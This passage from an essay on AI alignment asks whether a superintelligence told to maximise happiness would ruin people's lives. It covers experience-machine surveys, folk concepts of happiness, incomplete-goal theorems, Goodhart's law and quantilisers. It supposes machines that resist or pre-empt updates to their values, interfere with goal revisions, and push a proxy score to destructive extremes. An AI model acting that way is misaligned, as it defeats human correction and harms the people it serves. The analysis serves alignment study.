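But people's values change, so Hibbard wants the machine to relearn them regularly. He asks whether anyone would want the world today to run on the prejudices of past centuries. A machine that tries to satisfy today's values has a reason to prevent these updates, since it will pursue something else afterward. Hibbard discusses this conflict at length and makes the updates a fixed part of the machine's design, not something it can choose. Even if the machine could not cancel an update, it might try to stop people from changing their minds before the next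 one, so the remedy would have replaced its incentive to make people easier to please with an incentive to keep them as they are.

The machine should probably treat changes to people's values differently according to whether people endorse them. Mary would welcome help to stop wanting cake, and most parents want their children to learn things that will change what the children value. But the machine could not rely on asking people afterwards, because those it had talked into loving simulated forests would endorse that change too.

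### Whether preferences are a good guide

The philosopher Iason Gabriel objects that people often want things that are bad for them or for others. They also adapt to deprivation. A woman whose family never let her go to school may honestly say that she has no wish to go. A machine that learned from her would leave her without schooling, but one that overruled her would impose somebody else's idea of a good life. Extrapolation helps a little, since she might want an education if she knew what it was like. Gabriel thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different values could all accept as fair, not to discover one true account of what is good. On that approach, the machine might have to accommodate both hedonists and followers of Aristotle.

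Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out too much. A ranking may show that a man prefers visiting his mother to going to the cinema, but not whether he visits her out of love, duty or guilt, and a machine trying to make him happier would need that information. Some goods may also be impossible to compare. Someone choosing between a career abroad and staying near her family might neither prefer one nor think them equally good. If so, no single utility function describes what she values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on. This is sensible for an assistant, but no familiar role, not even that of a government, has standards for a machine that could remake the world.

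### The ants' problem

Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, doubts that people could sensibly instruct a machine as far above them as they are above ants. He imagines that ants have made humans serve them. In one story, the ants have given humans a deep satisfaction in killing anteaters, so the humans build enormous anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies to kill them there. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm. In another story, humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus spreads, the humans may lead infected ants away from the colony but may not make an antifungal, and many colonies die.

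Conitzer's version of value learning has a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. The Council studies what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer wonders whether there is any fact about what such ants would want, because an ant that could understand the question would no longer be much like an ant. The Council might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be following its own view of what is good for ants rather than the ants' view.

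Conitzer considers some replies. A superintelligence may not be that far ahead of people, who can learn a great deal through language and with help from AI. He finds this somewhat plausible but points out that people still struggle to understand quantum physics intuitively after a century. People might also settle for a machine that does less than it could, just as the humans who were not allowed to make an antifungal still kept some ants safe for a while. Or people might leave the machine to discover moral facts, if there are any, though Häggström's argument about hedonium shows why that could end badly for humanity.

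People may also be better placed than ants on happiness, because they can often judge a result without understanding how it came about. A patient who knows no chemistry can still say whether the anaesthetic worked. This helps most with pleasure and pain. If a machine improved her life by methods she could not understand, she could report that she felt better, but she might be unable to tell whether her choices were still her own.

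## Whether feeling good is enough to be happy

A person can tell whether she feels good even if she understands nothing of what a superintelligence has done to her life. Whether feeling good is enough depends on whether anything besides her feelings matters to how well her life goes, and on whether "happiness" in the instruction refers to anything besides feelings. These questions are separate, because a machine might follow the instruction exactly and ruin people's lives, or misread the word and do them no harm.

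### Nozick's machine

Nozick described his experience machine in 1974 and again in 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the later version. The machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you, and each feels exactly like the real thing. You can plan your whole life in advance, pick from a library if you run out of ideas, and leave some events to chance. Once connected, you forget that you chose to connect. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide machines for everyone, so you don't need to stay behind to help others. Nozick asks whether you would connect for the rest of your life.

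In the 1974 version, you connect for two years at a time. When researchers tried that version on students, 9 per cent of those who refused gave a reason like "getting out every two years would be depressing". A hedonist could give that reason too, but it doesn't apply to the 1989 version.

Nozick was attacking every theory on which only the way a life feels can make it good for the person living it. Hedonism is the best known, but the attack also covers the view that people benefit from believing they have what they want. His argument is most plausible as an inference to the best explanation:

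1. The machine would give people more pleasure than reality does, yet most of them refuse it.
2. The best explanation is that they care about contact with reality for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of so many people caring about it is that contact with reality is good for them.
4. So pleasure is not the only thing that is good for people.

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) lists more than two dozen authors who have stated or implied that the machine refutes such theories. Most of the experiments challenge the second step by looking for other reasons why people refuse.

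### Learning that you are already inside

In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story. He told students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along, and asked whether they wanted to leave. About 24 students received each version. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent of those told nothing about their real lives chose reality. Only 13 per cent chose it when told that they were really in a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent when told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

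The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13 per cent as the result of reversing the machine, which makes the change look much bigger than it was. Almost anyone would rather stay in a pleasant illusion than go to prison, and people can prefer that even if they value reality a good deal. The Monaco result is more informative. Hedonists and people who value reality would presumably both leave for the artist's life, but half the students stayed. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. The groups were so small, though, that the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is a single student.

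The students may also have had a better reason to stay. As Basil Smith pointed out in 2011, leaving the machine means losing everyone you know. Smith surveyed a more varied sample in two countries, using a story that stressed having to start life again, and 71 per cent chose to stay, compared with 59 per cent in the closest of De Brigard's versions. Someone who stays for the sake of her husband and children isn't showing a bias, even if they turn out to be simulations.

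De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends the explanation from bias and adds the example of people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But many of the people they meet there are real, so the example doesn't show that they would be content in a world where nobody else was real.

### How much of the refusal is attachment

De Brigard never gave his students the original story, so his results can't show how much difference the reversal made. Weijers gave it to first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of 79 (84 per cent) chose reality. About a third of those who chose reality disregarded part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Some said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick tells readers to set those aside.

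Weijers then changed the story in stages, and *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) gives the size of each effect. Removing distractions raised the share in favour of the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger should do, instead of what the student would do, added 12. In the last version, the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine, so neither choice would just continue the life he was used to. This added another 12. Altogether, the share rose from 16 per cent to 55.

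Only the final change isolates attachment to the present state, so attachment accounts for at least 12 of the roughly 40 points. It may account for more, because people are probably less attached to a stranger's way of life than to their own. But choosing for a stranger also differs in other ways. Someone who knows nothing about the stranger's plans or family may recommend comfort because it is the safe choice.

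Weijers concludes that his final version gives no strong evidence for or against theories in which only feelings matter. That is a fair conclusion about the theories. Still, 45 per cent of the students did not recommend the machine in his story, even though it offers a vastly more enjoyable life. Nearly all the students should have recommended it if they had accepted the story as written and judged by enjoyment alone.

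In 2018 Weijers tried a carefully worded version of the experience machine thought experiment on 140 Americans recruited online. He told them to ignore the effects on other people and say what would be best for themselves, and 42 per cent accepted the machine. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach either way, and 68 per cent accepted.

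Weijers takes this to show that reality is worth about half as much to people once they have lost the relationships in it. The result is hard for a hedonist to explain, because both groups could expect the machine to supply convincing, improved versions of the people they loved. If only feelings mattered, where the real people were should have made little difference. The shift of 26 points suggests that much of what people value in reality is contact with particular people. But some participants may have been unable to stop worrying about the families they would leave behind, despite the instructions.

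Weijers also found that people who had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept, as were those with an interest in virtual reality. He warns that these links may be due to chance, because he tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests. If the link with depression is real, a superintelligence that offered everyone the machine would be more likely to get a yes from people who felt depressed, whose lives it might have improved in other ways.

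### The pill and the philosophers

In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven asked people about a pill instead of the experience machine. The pill would make them feel much better without changing how they perceive the world, so someone who took it would still see her real friends and do her real job. 53 per cent said they would take the pill, compared with 29 per cent who said they would enter the machine.

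The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing whether to take the pill is different from choosing whether to enter Nozick's machine. The pill leaves people in the real world, so those who refuse it are holding on to feelings that fit their circumstances. A woman on the pill, for example, would presumably feel wonderful at her father's funeral. The objection is correct, and it makes the pill more relevant to a superintelligence. The electrodes and the drip in the catastrophe stories change how people feel without giving them a false world, so they resemble the pill more than Nozick's machine. About half the participants in this experiment would take the pill.

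In 2018, Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers answer more carefully than other people by giving both groups several versions of the experience machine. The philosophers contradicted themselves from one version to the next and were only slightly more consistent than the others. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers had ignored or embellished part of the story (one wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son"), compared with 39 per cent of the others.

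### Two lives that feel the same

Some philosophers no longer ask whether people would plug into an experience machine. Crisp instead asks readers to compare two lives that feel identical throughout. In one, a person really writes a great novel, makes discoveries and loves other people. In the other, she is in a machine and only seems to do these things. This comparison doesn't require anyone to leave a familiar life. A hedonist has to call the two lives equally good because they contain the same pleasure, but most people seem to think the real one is better. Rowland gave survey participants a similar choice about a stranger in 2017. More than 90 per cent preferred the real life, but they could not answer that the two were equal.

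Hedonists have two replies. Singer and de Lazari-Radek say that the real novelist does more good in the world, so people may be admiring her life rather than judging how good it is for her. The other reply is that both lives contain the same amount of pleasure, so choosing the real one gives up none. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that hedonism is true. Both lives contain 100 units of pleasure, and she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that contact with reality is worth another 20. The expected value of the real life is then 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 102, against 100 for the other, so she should choose the real life even though she thinks hedonism is very likely true.

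The second reply explains why someone would choose one life over the other better than it explains why they would firmly believe that one is much worse. If people would give up a lot of pleasure for the real life, a small doubt about hedonism can't be the reason. Neither test is enough on its own. The original machine asked people to give up pleasure, but it didn't separate how much they value reality from their attachments and fears. Comparing identical lives removes attachment and fear, but it also removes the sacrifice of pleasure.

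### Wanting and liking

In the LessWrong post *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, Muehlhauser imagines a harsher machine to argue against people who would have a superintelligence maximise pleasure. The machine would give you the greatest possible pleasure for an abnormally long life, and its operators would fire you into deep space at close to the speed of light so that nobody could disturb you. He says most people refuse the offer.

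Muehlhauser supports their answer with research on the brain, which has partly separate systems for wanting things and for liking them. Mice with raised dopamine levels work harder for sweet food but show no more signs of enjoying it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as ever. He concludes that people desire more than pleasure, so programming a machine to maximise pleasure won't work.

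The research supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. If wanting and liking can separate, a refusal shows what people want, and a hedonist can say that people want some things that do them no good. The research also suggests that a literal dopamine drip might leave people craving more of it without enjoying it much, so a competent pleasure maximiser would choose a different drug.

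The experiments neither refute hedonism nor support it. Attachment, worry about other people and distrust of the machine explain a large part of the refusals, but even in the versions most favourable to the machine, between a third and a half of people turn down a life that would feel far better. Although surveys can't establish what is good for anyone, these show that a superintelligence would be acting without a consensus if it treated feelings as the only thing that mattered.

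### Happy poisoners

The word "happiness" might refer only to feelings, even if other things matter in life. Feldman thinks it ordinarily does, and that only philosophers and people whose instincts philosophers have spoiled use "happy" to mean living well. Philippa Foot disagreed. She said that a Nazi war criminal who had run a death camp and escaped to Brazil could not be truly happy there, however content he felt.

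Phillips, Nyholm and Liao use six studies to defend a position between these two in *The Good in Happiness*. They think people decide whether someone is happy by considering his state of mind, not his life as a whole, but also by asking whether he ought to feel that way. On this account, happiness is roughly feeling good when one should.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Jonathan Phillips and his colleagues, including Gruber and Knobe, published in 2017. They recruited 294 members of the public and 299 academics, 34 of them experts on happiness. Participants read about people who felt good almost every day, hardly ever felt bad and were highly satisfied with their lives. Sarah, a nurse in a children's hospital, feels this way in one version because she gives sick children vitamins that taste like gummy bears, and in the other because she poisons them with pesticide. Another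 pair of stories was about an uncle who either reads to his niece or sexually abuses her, and a third was about a janitor who either helps disabled students or steals from lockers to buy alcohol.

Participants rated their agreement that the person was happy from 1 to 7. The researchers excluded anyone who denied that the person had the feelings in the story. The good characters averaged 6.34 and the bad ones 5.44 among participants who read about only one person, and 6.48 and 5.63 among those who read both versions. The happiness experts also rated the good characters happier, although the standard definition of happiness in their field covers only feelings and satisfaction.

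### The cheerful slaveholder

In the working paper *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) reanalyse these results and draw the opposite conclusion. They first point out that 5.5 is well above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants thought the bad characters were happy, though somewhat less happy than the good ones. This does not support the view of Plato and Aristotle that a wicked person cannot be happy at all.

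The difference in average scores came entirely from a third of the people who judged both versions. The other 67 per cent gave the good and bad characters the same score. The share giving equal scores was about 80 per cent for the nurse, 60 per cent for the janitor and 50 per cent for the uncle. This order is strange if people were responding to wickedness, since the nurse's poisoning of children is much worse than the janitor's stealing from lockers.

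Several participants said that the uncle had a sick mind or was secretly unhappy, and that the janitor was an alcoholic. They seem to have doubted that such people could feel as good as the story claimed, which may explain their answers. If so, they were using an ordinary psychological idea of happiness and rejecting part of the story, much as some people rejected parts of Nozick's.

Kneer and Haybron therefore looked for wrongdoing that a contented person could plausibly commit. They gave 164 native English speakers one of two pairs of stories. The first pair compares Simon, who owns a plantation in the American South in the early 1800s, with Bernard, a doctor who has cured many people. Simon's slaves live in harsh conditions, and he pays little attention to them, as is usual in his region. Both men have close families, are cheerful and relaxed, and sleep well. The second pair compares a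 medieval warrior who tortures captives with a merciful trader.

About four in five participants gave the good and bad characters the same score for happiness, and the bad ones averaged nearly 6 out of 7. When asked directly what they meant by calling someone happy, about four in five said they meant only that the person had a positive state of mind, and the rest said they also meant that the person was good. More religious participants were slightly less likely to let morality affect their scores.

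The stories about Simon and Bernard differ slightly. Simon takes "great pleasure in everyday activities", while Bernard "takes pleasure in many everyday activities". Simon's extra pleasure could have cancelled out a small moral penalty. But this difference can't explain the answers to the direct question, so the main result looks sound for English speakers. The researchers caution that it may not hold beyond speakers of American English, and a superintelligence might receive the instruction in any language.

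### When the feelings rest on a lie

False beliefs seem to affect whether people call someone "happy" about as little as immorality does. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues describe earlier studies by Kneer and Haybron about a man who is cheerful and satisfied only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated him before and after they learned the truth about his relationships. His state of mind largely determined every rating, but learning the truth changed ratings of whether he was "doing well" or had a "good life" more than ratings of whether he was "happy". Haybron's informal survey, summarised in *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, suggests that "happy life" is closer in meaning to well-being than "happy" is.

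The contrast is sharpest in Kneer and Haybron's *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* (2024). They asked 283 people about the slaveholder, the warrior and a businessman whose work harms people in a distant country, each paired with a decent man who felt the same. About three-quarters rated the two men in each pair equally happy, and a similar share said the two were doing equally well, but only a small minority thought their lives were equally good. People rated the decent men's lives near the top of the scale and the others' around the middle.

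People also give feelings the most weight when they judge well-being. Bronsteen and colleagues wrote stories about a painter called Richard, varying how happy he was, whether he had wanted to be a painter and how much he achieved. They then asked people how well his life went for him. All three affected the answers, and his happiness had an especially large effect.

### What the instruction permits

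The table combines the two disputes, taking Nozick's machine as the outcome.

| | "Happiness" means only a state of mind | "Happiness" also requires truth or goodness |
|---|---|---|
| Only feelings matter | The machine follows the instruction, and people benefit | The machine misreads the instruction, but people benefit anyway |
| Other things matter too | The machine follows the instruction, and people lose something important | The machine misreads the instruction, and people lose something important |

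Studies of how people use the word suggest that, for most English speakers, feeling good is enough to be happy. Someone in Nozick's experience machine would be cheerful, satisfied and untroubled, so she would be happy in the usual sense. But surveys about plugging into the machine suggest that many people want more than happiness. For them the instruction itself would be at fault, because a superintelligence that understood English perfectly could do what they asked without giving them what they wanted.

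It is less certain that someone whose pleasure centres were stimulated by electrodes would count as happy. Simon and the deceived man are calm and satisfied as well as pleased, and they feel good about families, friends and hobbies that they have or think they have. None of these studies asked about someone who feels intense pleasure and nothing else. They show that a person can be happy without being good or well informed, but they don't show that pleasure alone is enough. If ordinary speakers also require satisfaction and peace of mind, a machine that only stimulated pleasure centres would be misreading the word "happiness" after all. It could correct the mistake by stimulating satisfaction and calm too, but most opponents of the electrodes would think this only slightly better.

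Between a fifth and a third of participants let morality affect their judgments of happiness, so a machine that adopted the most common meaning of "happiness" would misread the instruction if it came from one of them. The makers could avoid some of this problem by asking for good lives instead of happiness. The machine would then have to consider what people do as well as how they feel. But it would also have to decide how far a pleasant life can make up for cruelty, and the slaveholder's score, near the middle of the scale, is little help with that.

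## Whether leaving out one component ruins the rest

Even if happiness takes more than good feelings, the harm a machine would do by pursuing only the feelings could be large or small. Yudkowsky's comparison with a phone number, where one wrong digit is enough to fail, implies that getting nearly everything right could be worth almost nothing. But people often give up parts of a good life without ruining it. A surgeon may sacrifice most of her evenings to work she loves and be glad she did. If a superintelligence left out one component, the result might be nearly worthless or still good, depending on how far that component falls and whether the others can make up for it.

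### A theorem about incomplete goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) comes closest to proving that omissions are disastrous. In its model, the world is described by a list of things people care about, each measured by a number that people want to be higher. Increasing any one of them uses limited resources, so they can't all increase without limit, and each has a lowest possible level. People give a machine a goal that includes only some of the things on the list, and the machine keeps changing the world for as long as it can raise its score on that goal.

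If the machine ever settles on a final state, everything its goal leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. Suppose the goal omits friendship, and the machine has finished while people still have some friends. Even if it doesn't dislike friendship, it could get a higher score by taking away a little friendship and spending the freed resources on something the goal mentions, so it can't have finished.

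People might be able to live with the floor, so the main theorem concerns when the result is terrible. For any level of value, however low, the machine will eventually bring people down to that level or below it if the floor of something it ignores is low enough. This is true wherever the world starts and whichever things the makers include, as long as they leave something out and the machine always prefers more of what they include.

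The theorem holds only if, for every level of value to people, the possible states at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If this condition fails, a machine could pursue at least one incomplete goal to the end without making people worse off in this way.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler test, which uses what they call sensitivity:

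Sensitivity = value gained from a little more of something ÷ resources it takes to provide

The condition holds if each extra amount of a thing adds no more value than the last, and the added value shrinks towards zero as people get more of it. The value and resource use of different things must also add up to the totals, and providing a little more must always take a non-negligible amount of resources. Diminishing returns are common. For example, the first free hour of a day usually matters more to someone than the tenth.

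### Pleasure and autonomy

Suppose that 100 units of some resource, such as people's time, are divided between pleasure and autonomy. An hour of bliss arranged by a machine can't also be spent running one's own affairs. If pleasure gets *p* units and autonomy gets *a*, the true value of people's lives is ln *p* + ln *a*, where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly as a number grows. The machine's makers forget autonomy and tell it to maximise pleasure.

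| Pleasure (the machine's score) | Autonomy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |

As pleasure rises from 20 to 50, the machine's score rises and people's lives improve, as its makers hoped, so anyone who checked on it would have good reason to let it continue. When pleasure reaches 80, people have four times as much as they started with but are no better off than they were at the start. The worst damage comes after that, when they have little autonomy left. If autonomy could fall to 0.01, the true value would be about 0, and it would keep falling without limit as autonomy approached zero. The machine's score rises throughout, so the makers could not tell from the score when to stop.

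The conclusion depends heavily on the choice of logarithms. Adding the logarithms of two numbers ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the numbers, so the example assumes that pleasure is worth nothing without any autonomy. If the true value were *p* + *a*, it would stay at 100 however much autonomy people lost. A hedonist would say that the true value is *p* alone and that the makers were right to leave autonomy out.

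An omission does less damage in an example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The designers of a website care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four amounts, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. The best the designers can do is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A machine that maximised only revenue and engagement, weighted equally, would produce about 7 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. Leaving out half the list therefore reduces the total by about 30 per cent, which is serious but not ruinous. The theorem shows how an omission could be ruinous, but people still have to judge whether autonomy, or any other component, is valuable in a way that would make leaving it out ruinous.

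### Where the theorem stops applying

The machine can't do much harm if the floor is high. Suppose something about human beings prevents autonomy from ever falling below 30. The machine would then finish with pleasure at 70 and a true value of 7.65, which is higher than at the start.

A superintelligence might also increase the stock of resources, which the theorem treats as limited. If it turned 100 units into 10,000 and left people with 1 unit of autonomy, the true value would be 9.21, the highest figure so far. The formula allows enough pleasure to make up for any loss of autonomy unless people lose all of it. Many opponents of the electrodes would reject the formula for that reason, but anyone who accepts it has to admit that a powerful machine could leave people better off even if its instruction omitted autonomy.

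The theorem also assumes that the components always compete, but in ordinary life improving one often improves others. A doctor who treats a man's arthritis reduces his pain and lets him do his own shopping again. A machine that pursues one component will therefore often improve others too, at least until it finds an easier method that doesn't.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss two ways to prevent the loss. One is to make the machine keep everything outside its goal at its present level. Any rise in its score would then be a real improvement. But it is hard to make a machine preserve a large number of things that nobody has listed. The rule could also stop it from doing any good. In the pleasure example, all 100 units are already in use, so keeping autonomy at 80 means keeping pleasure at 20.

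The other way is to keep revising the goal. At the start of the example, one more unit of pleasure adds about 0.05 to the true value and one more unit of autonomy adds only about 0.01, so people are right to ask for pleasure. When the two amounts reach 50, an extra unit of either adds the same value, and people should stop the machine or change its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that frequent revisions of this kind guarantee improvement, up to a point, if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with the revisions. These conditions would be hard to meet with a machine that thinks much faster than its makers.

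Adding autonomy to the goal would fix the example, but *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that gaps like this are a fundamental problem and not just the result of poor engineering. Economists and legal scholars have spent decades studying contracts that fail to cover every situation. Such contracts work as well as they do partly because people fill in the gaps. A shop assistant whose boss tells him to increase sales knows that he shouldn't frighten customers into buying things, even if nobody has mentioned it. The paper argues that AI systems will need the same ability to treat a community's disapproval of an action as a reason against it. An incomplete goal would do much less damage in a machine with that ability.

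### Measures that rise and fall together

In the theorem, the components trade off against one another, but surveys suggest that in real lives they rise and fall together. For *Measuring well-being* (2017), Goodman, Disabato and colleagues gave 517 American adults, recruited online, questionnaires on Diener's subjective well-being and Seligman's five PERMA elements. They estimated a correlation of 0.98 between the general factors underlying the two sets of answers. If the correlation were 1, a person's position on one factor would exactly predict her position on the other.

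Both sets include pleasant feelings, which might explain the result, but the correlation was still 0.95 when the researchers removed happiness and positive emotion. They also looked for distinct types of people, such as those with plenty of meaning but little satisfaction. They found three groups, who scored low, medium or high on more or less everything.

Larger studies have found similar results. Goodman and colleagues describe a 2016 study of 7,617 people by Disabato and others, in which hedonic and eudaimonic well-being correlated above 0.90 in each of seven world regions. The participants came from 109 countries, according to The Creativity Post's *How Many Ways Can We Measure Well-Being?*. In another study, of 41,461 people, feeling good and functioning well correlated at 0.97. If these figures are a good guide, a government that made its citizens feel better by ordinary means could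 probably ignore meaning without doing much harm.

But the size of the correlation depends on the statistical method. The 0.98 comes from a method that assigns each measure to only one of the two factors, which can make the factors look more alike than they are. When Goodman and colleagues let every measure reflect both factors, the correlation fell to 0.85, and the factors no longer matched Diener's and Seligman's lists. *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)* (Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan, 2025) reports that Mohsen Joshanloo used the more flexible method and found correlations of only 0.30 to 0.60 between subjective, psychological and social well-being. *A two-dimensional conceptual framework for understanding mental well-being* also reports that Ryff's measures of growth, purpose and autonomy group separately from measures of mood and satisfaction.

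The very high figures also compare broad factors rather than single components. Two exams with different questions can rank a class in almost the same order, even though many pupils who can do fractions can't do geometry. In the American sample, the average correlation between two individual measures was 0.61. Life satisfaction and meaning correlated at 0.69, but engagement and relationships at only 0.37. Disabato and colleagues now propose a general factor of well-being, called "h", much like general intelligence, but they still regard positive feelings and meaning as "clearly different constructs". Those two tend to correlate between 0.38 and 0.54. The lower figures are more relevant to a machine that might act on one component at a time. Even these may be too high, because participants rated themselves, and someone in a good mood may give cheerful answers to every question.

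### Why strong pursuit can break a correlation

Goodhart's law, which Heylighen treats as equivalent to Campbell's law in social science, describes what can happen when people act on a correlation like this. The more they use a measure as a target, the less reliable it becomes. For example, teachers whose schools depend on test results drill pupils for the test instead of helping them understand the subject. Scientists who need a long list of publications split their work into fragments and publish each one separately.

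David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional form of Goodhart's law arises because a measure only partly reflects what people care about. Suppose a machine looks for the most cheerful people alive so that it can copy their way of life. If cheerfulness and meaning correlate at 0.61 and the relationship is linear, people who are 3 standard deviations above average in cheerfulness will typically be about 1.8 above average in meaning. The lives the machine copies are less exceptional in meaning than in cheerfulness, but they are still more meaningful than average, so the result is disappointing but not ruinous.

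The extremal form arises when the machine pushes beyond the range where people observed the correlation. Among hungry people, those who eat more are healthier, but this doesn't show that eating 10,000 calories a day would be healthier still. None of the surveys covers anyone whose pleasure a superintelligence has pushed as high as it can go, so the correlations can't show how much meaning such a person would have.

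In the causal form, two things go together because something else produces both. Close friends cheer people up and also give them someone to live for. A machine that produced the cheerfulness directly would leave people with as many friends as before, or fewer if they stopped bothering to see them. Even a correlation of 0.98 in a survey would not show what would happen if somebody changed one of the two things by a new method.

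In the adversarial form, other people exploit the measure for their own purposes. If the machine gave money to towns with high happiness scores, some mayors would coach residents to rate their happiness 10 out of 10.

The extremal and causal forms are the most worrying in a superintelligence, because they can occur without any cheating and can reverse a correlation instead of just weakening it. Neither is inevitable, since a machine that used the usual means of making people happier would probably keep the correlation intact. The danger begins when the machine has a more efficient method, and a superintelligence is much more likely to have one than a ministry of health is.

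### Income and electrodes

Some components have already diverged without any superintelligence. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson reviews the effects of income and notes that people in richer countries report more satisfaction with life. In Gallup World Poll data from 2019 to 2021, the correlation between life satisfaction and the logarithm of GDP per person was about 0.8. Because the relationship is logarithmic, each extra dollar adds less than the one before, but Stevenson finds no clear point at which more money stops helping.

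When Gallup asked people in 132 nations whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning, those in poor nations were more likely to say yes. Shigehiro Oishi and Diener found that this difference disappeared once they took religion into account, since people in poor nations tend to be more religious. A nation's average income has little relationship with whether its people felt bored, felt proud of something they did, or did something interesting the day before.

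In 2024, the Japanese government began asking people how much *ikigai* (purpose or meaning in life) they feel. People with higher incomes report slightly more of it, but the link is much weaker than the one between income and life satisfaction, and volunteering and community activities matter more. Stevenson concludes that income alone does very little for meaning. She doesn't conclude that it does harm, but she says meaning may decline if the pursuit of income crowds out friends, volunteering or church.

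These findings are compatible with the high correlations in the surveys. Within a country, satisfied people may also tend to find their lives meaningful, even if raising everyone's income increases satisfaction without adding meaning. A machine that made everybody rich might therefore do less for them than the survey correlations suggest. But people in rich countries still find some meaning in their lives, so although this is evidence that satisfaction can rise without meaning, it isn't evidence that the result is ruinous.

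Brain stimulation is a more extreme case. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes into patients' brains and let some of them press a button to stimulate themselves. One young man, B-19, pressed it more than a thousand times in a single session and protested when the researchers disconnected him. Heath thought the stimulation gave him intense pleasure. But the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach later suggested that the electrodes may have made him want the stimulation without liking it, because the reports show that he badly wanted to press the button again but contain little evidence that he enjoyed it.

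The evidence is old and concerns very few patients, and nobody can now ask B-19 how the stimulation felt. But if Berridge and Kringelbach are right, stimulating his brain directly separated wanting from liking, as raised dopamine did in mice. How hard people work for something is normally a fair sign of how much they enjoy it, but a machine that relied on that sign would have judged B-19 to be extremely happy.

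### If the instruction is only to increase

The theorem concerns a machine that pursues its goal as far as it can. An instruction to increase happiness doesn't require that, and a modest increase helps in the worked example, where any level of pleasure between 20 and 80 leaves people better off than they were at 20. The early gains are also the largest. Raising pleasure from 20 to 30 increases the true value from 7.38 to 7.65, which is about 60 per cent of the improvement possible from dividing the 100 units differently.

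A small increase is safe only if the machine isn't wasteful, because limiting how far the score rises does not limit how much the machine destroys along the way. Suppose it raises pleasure from 20 to 21 by a careless method that reduces autonomy from 80 to 10. It has obeyed the instruction, but the true value has fallen to 5.35. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if people have to guard against the worst possible behaviour of this kind, the best they can do is switch the machine off immediately.

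The makers might tell the machine to stop once people have enough. A target of "at least 50" doesn't do this, since a world with pleasure at 99 also meets it. "As close to 50 as possible" excludes that world, but the machine may then keep building instruments to become surer that it has hit the target, as in Bostrom's argument about infrastructure. The makers also have to choose the number without knowing what they have left out. A cautious target such as 30 protects best against this ignorance, but people then forgo some real improvements.

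Quantilisers, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit how hard the machine searches for the best plan. The makers begin with a range of plans that they consider fairly safe, such as those that competent human officials might propose. The machine ranks these by how much happiness it expects from them, then picks one at random from the top 1 per cent, say, instead of taking the very best. If one plan in a million from the original range would be catastrophic, the chance of picking a catastrophic plan is at most

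(1 ÷ 1,000,000) ÷ 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

This bound holds even if the machine gives every catastrophic plan a very high score. A maximiser has no such protection, because it might choose the one catastrophic plan with the highest score.

The protection depends on how safe the original range of plans is, and a plan that is harmless when officials carry it out may be harmful when a superintelligence does. Small risks also add up, so a machine that made 10,000 such choices might be expected to cause one catastrophe. If the makers want much better results than officials could achieve, they have to limit the machine to a smaller fraction of top plans. If that fraction is one in a million, the bound on the probability of catastrophe rises to 1 and no longer offers any protection.

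Heylighen takes up an older idea from Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Ashby thought that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits, not pushing one quantity as high as possible. A healthy body, for example, keeps its temperature and blood sugar within narrow ranges. If the machine in the example had to keep both pleasure and autonomy between 30 and 70, its worst possible result while using all 100 units would be 7.65, which is still an improvement.

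Unlike minimum levels, upper limits remove the reward for pushing any component to an extreme, so the machine has less reason to take resources from whatever its makers forgot. But it may still take some, because a variable that isn't on the list has no limits to protect it. Heylighen himself argues that nobody could write a complete utility function, since the variables interact in too many ways to map. A complete set of limits faces the same difficulty, because the right range for one variable often depends on the others. For example, a man with a new baby can be exhausted, anxious and short of free time without anything being wrong, but a machine that kept each of these within its normal range might conclude that he would be better off without the baby.

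## Whether a system that understands happiness will pursue it

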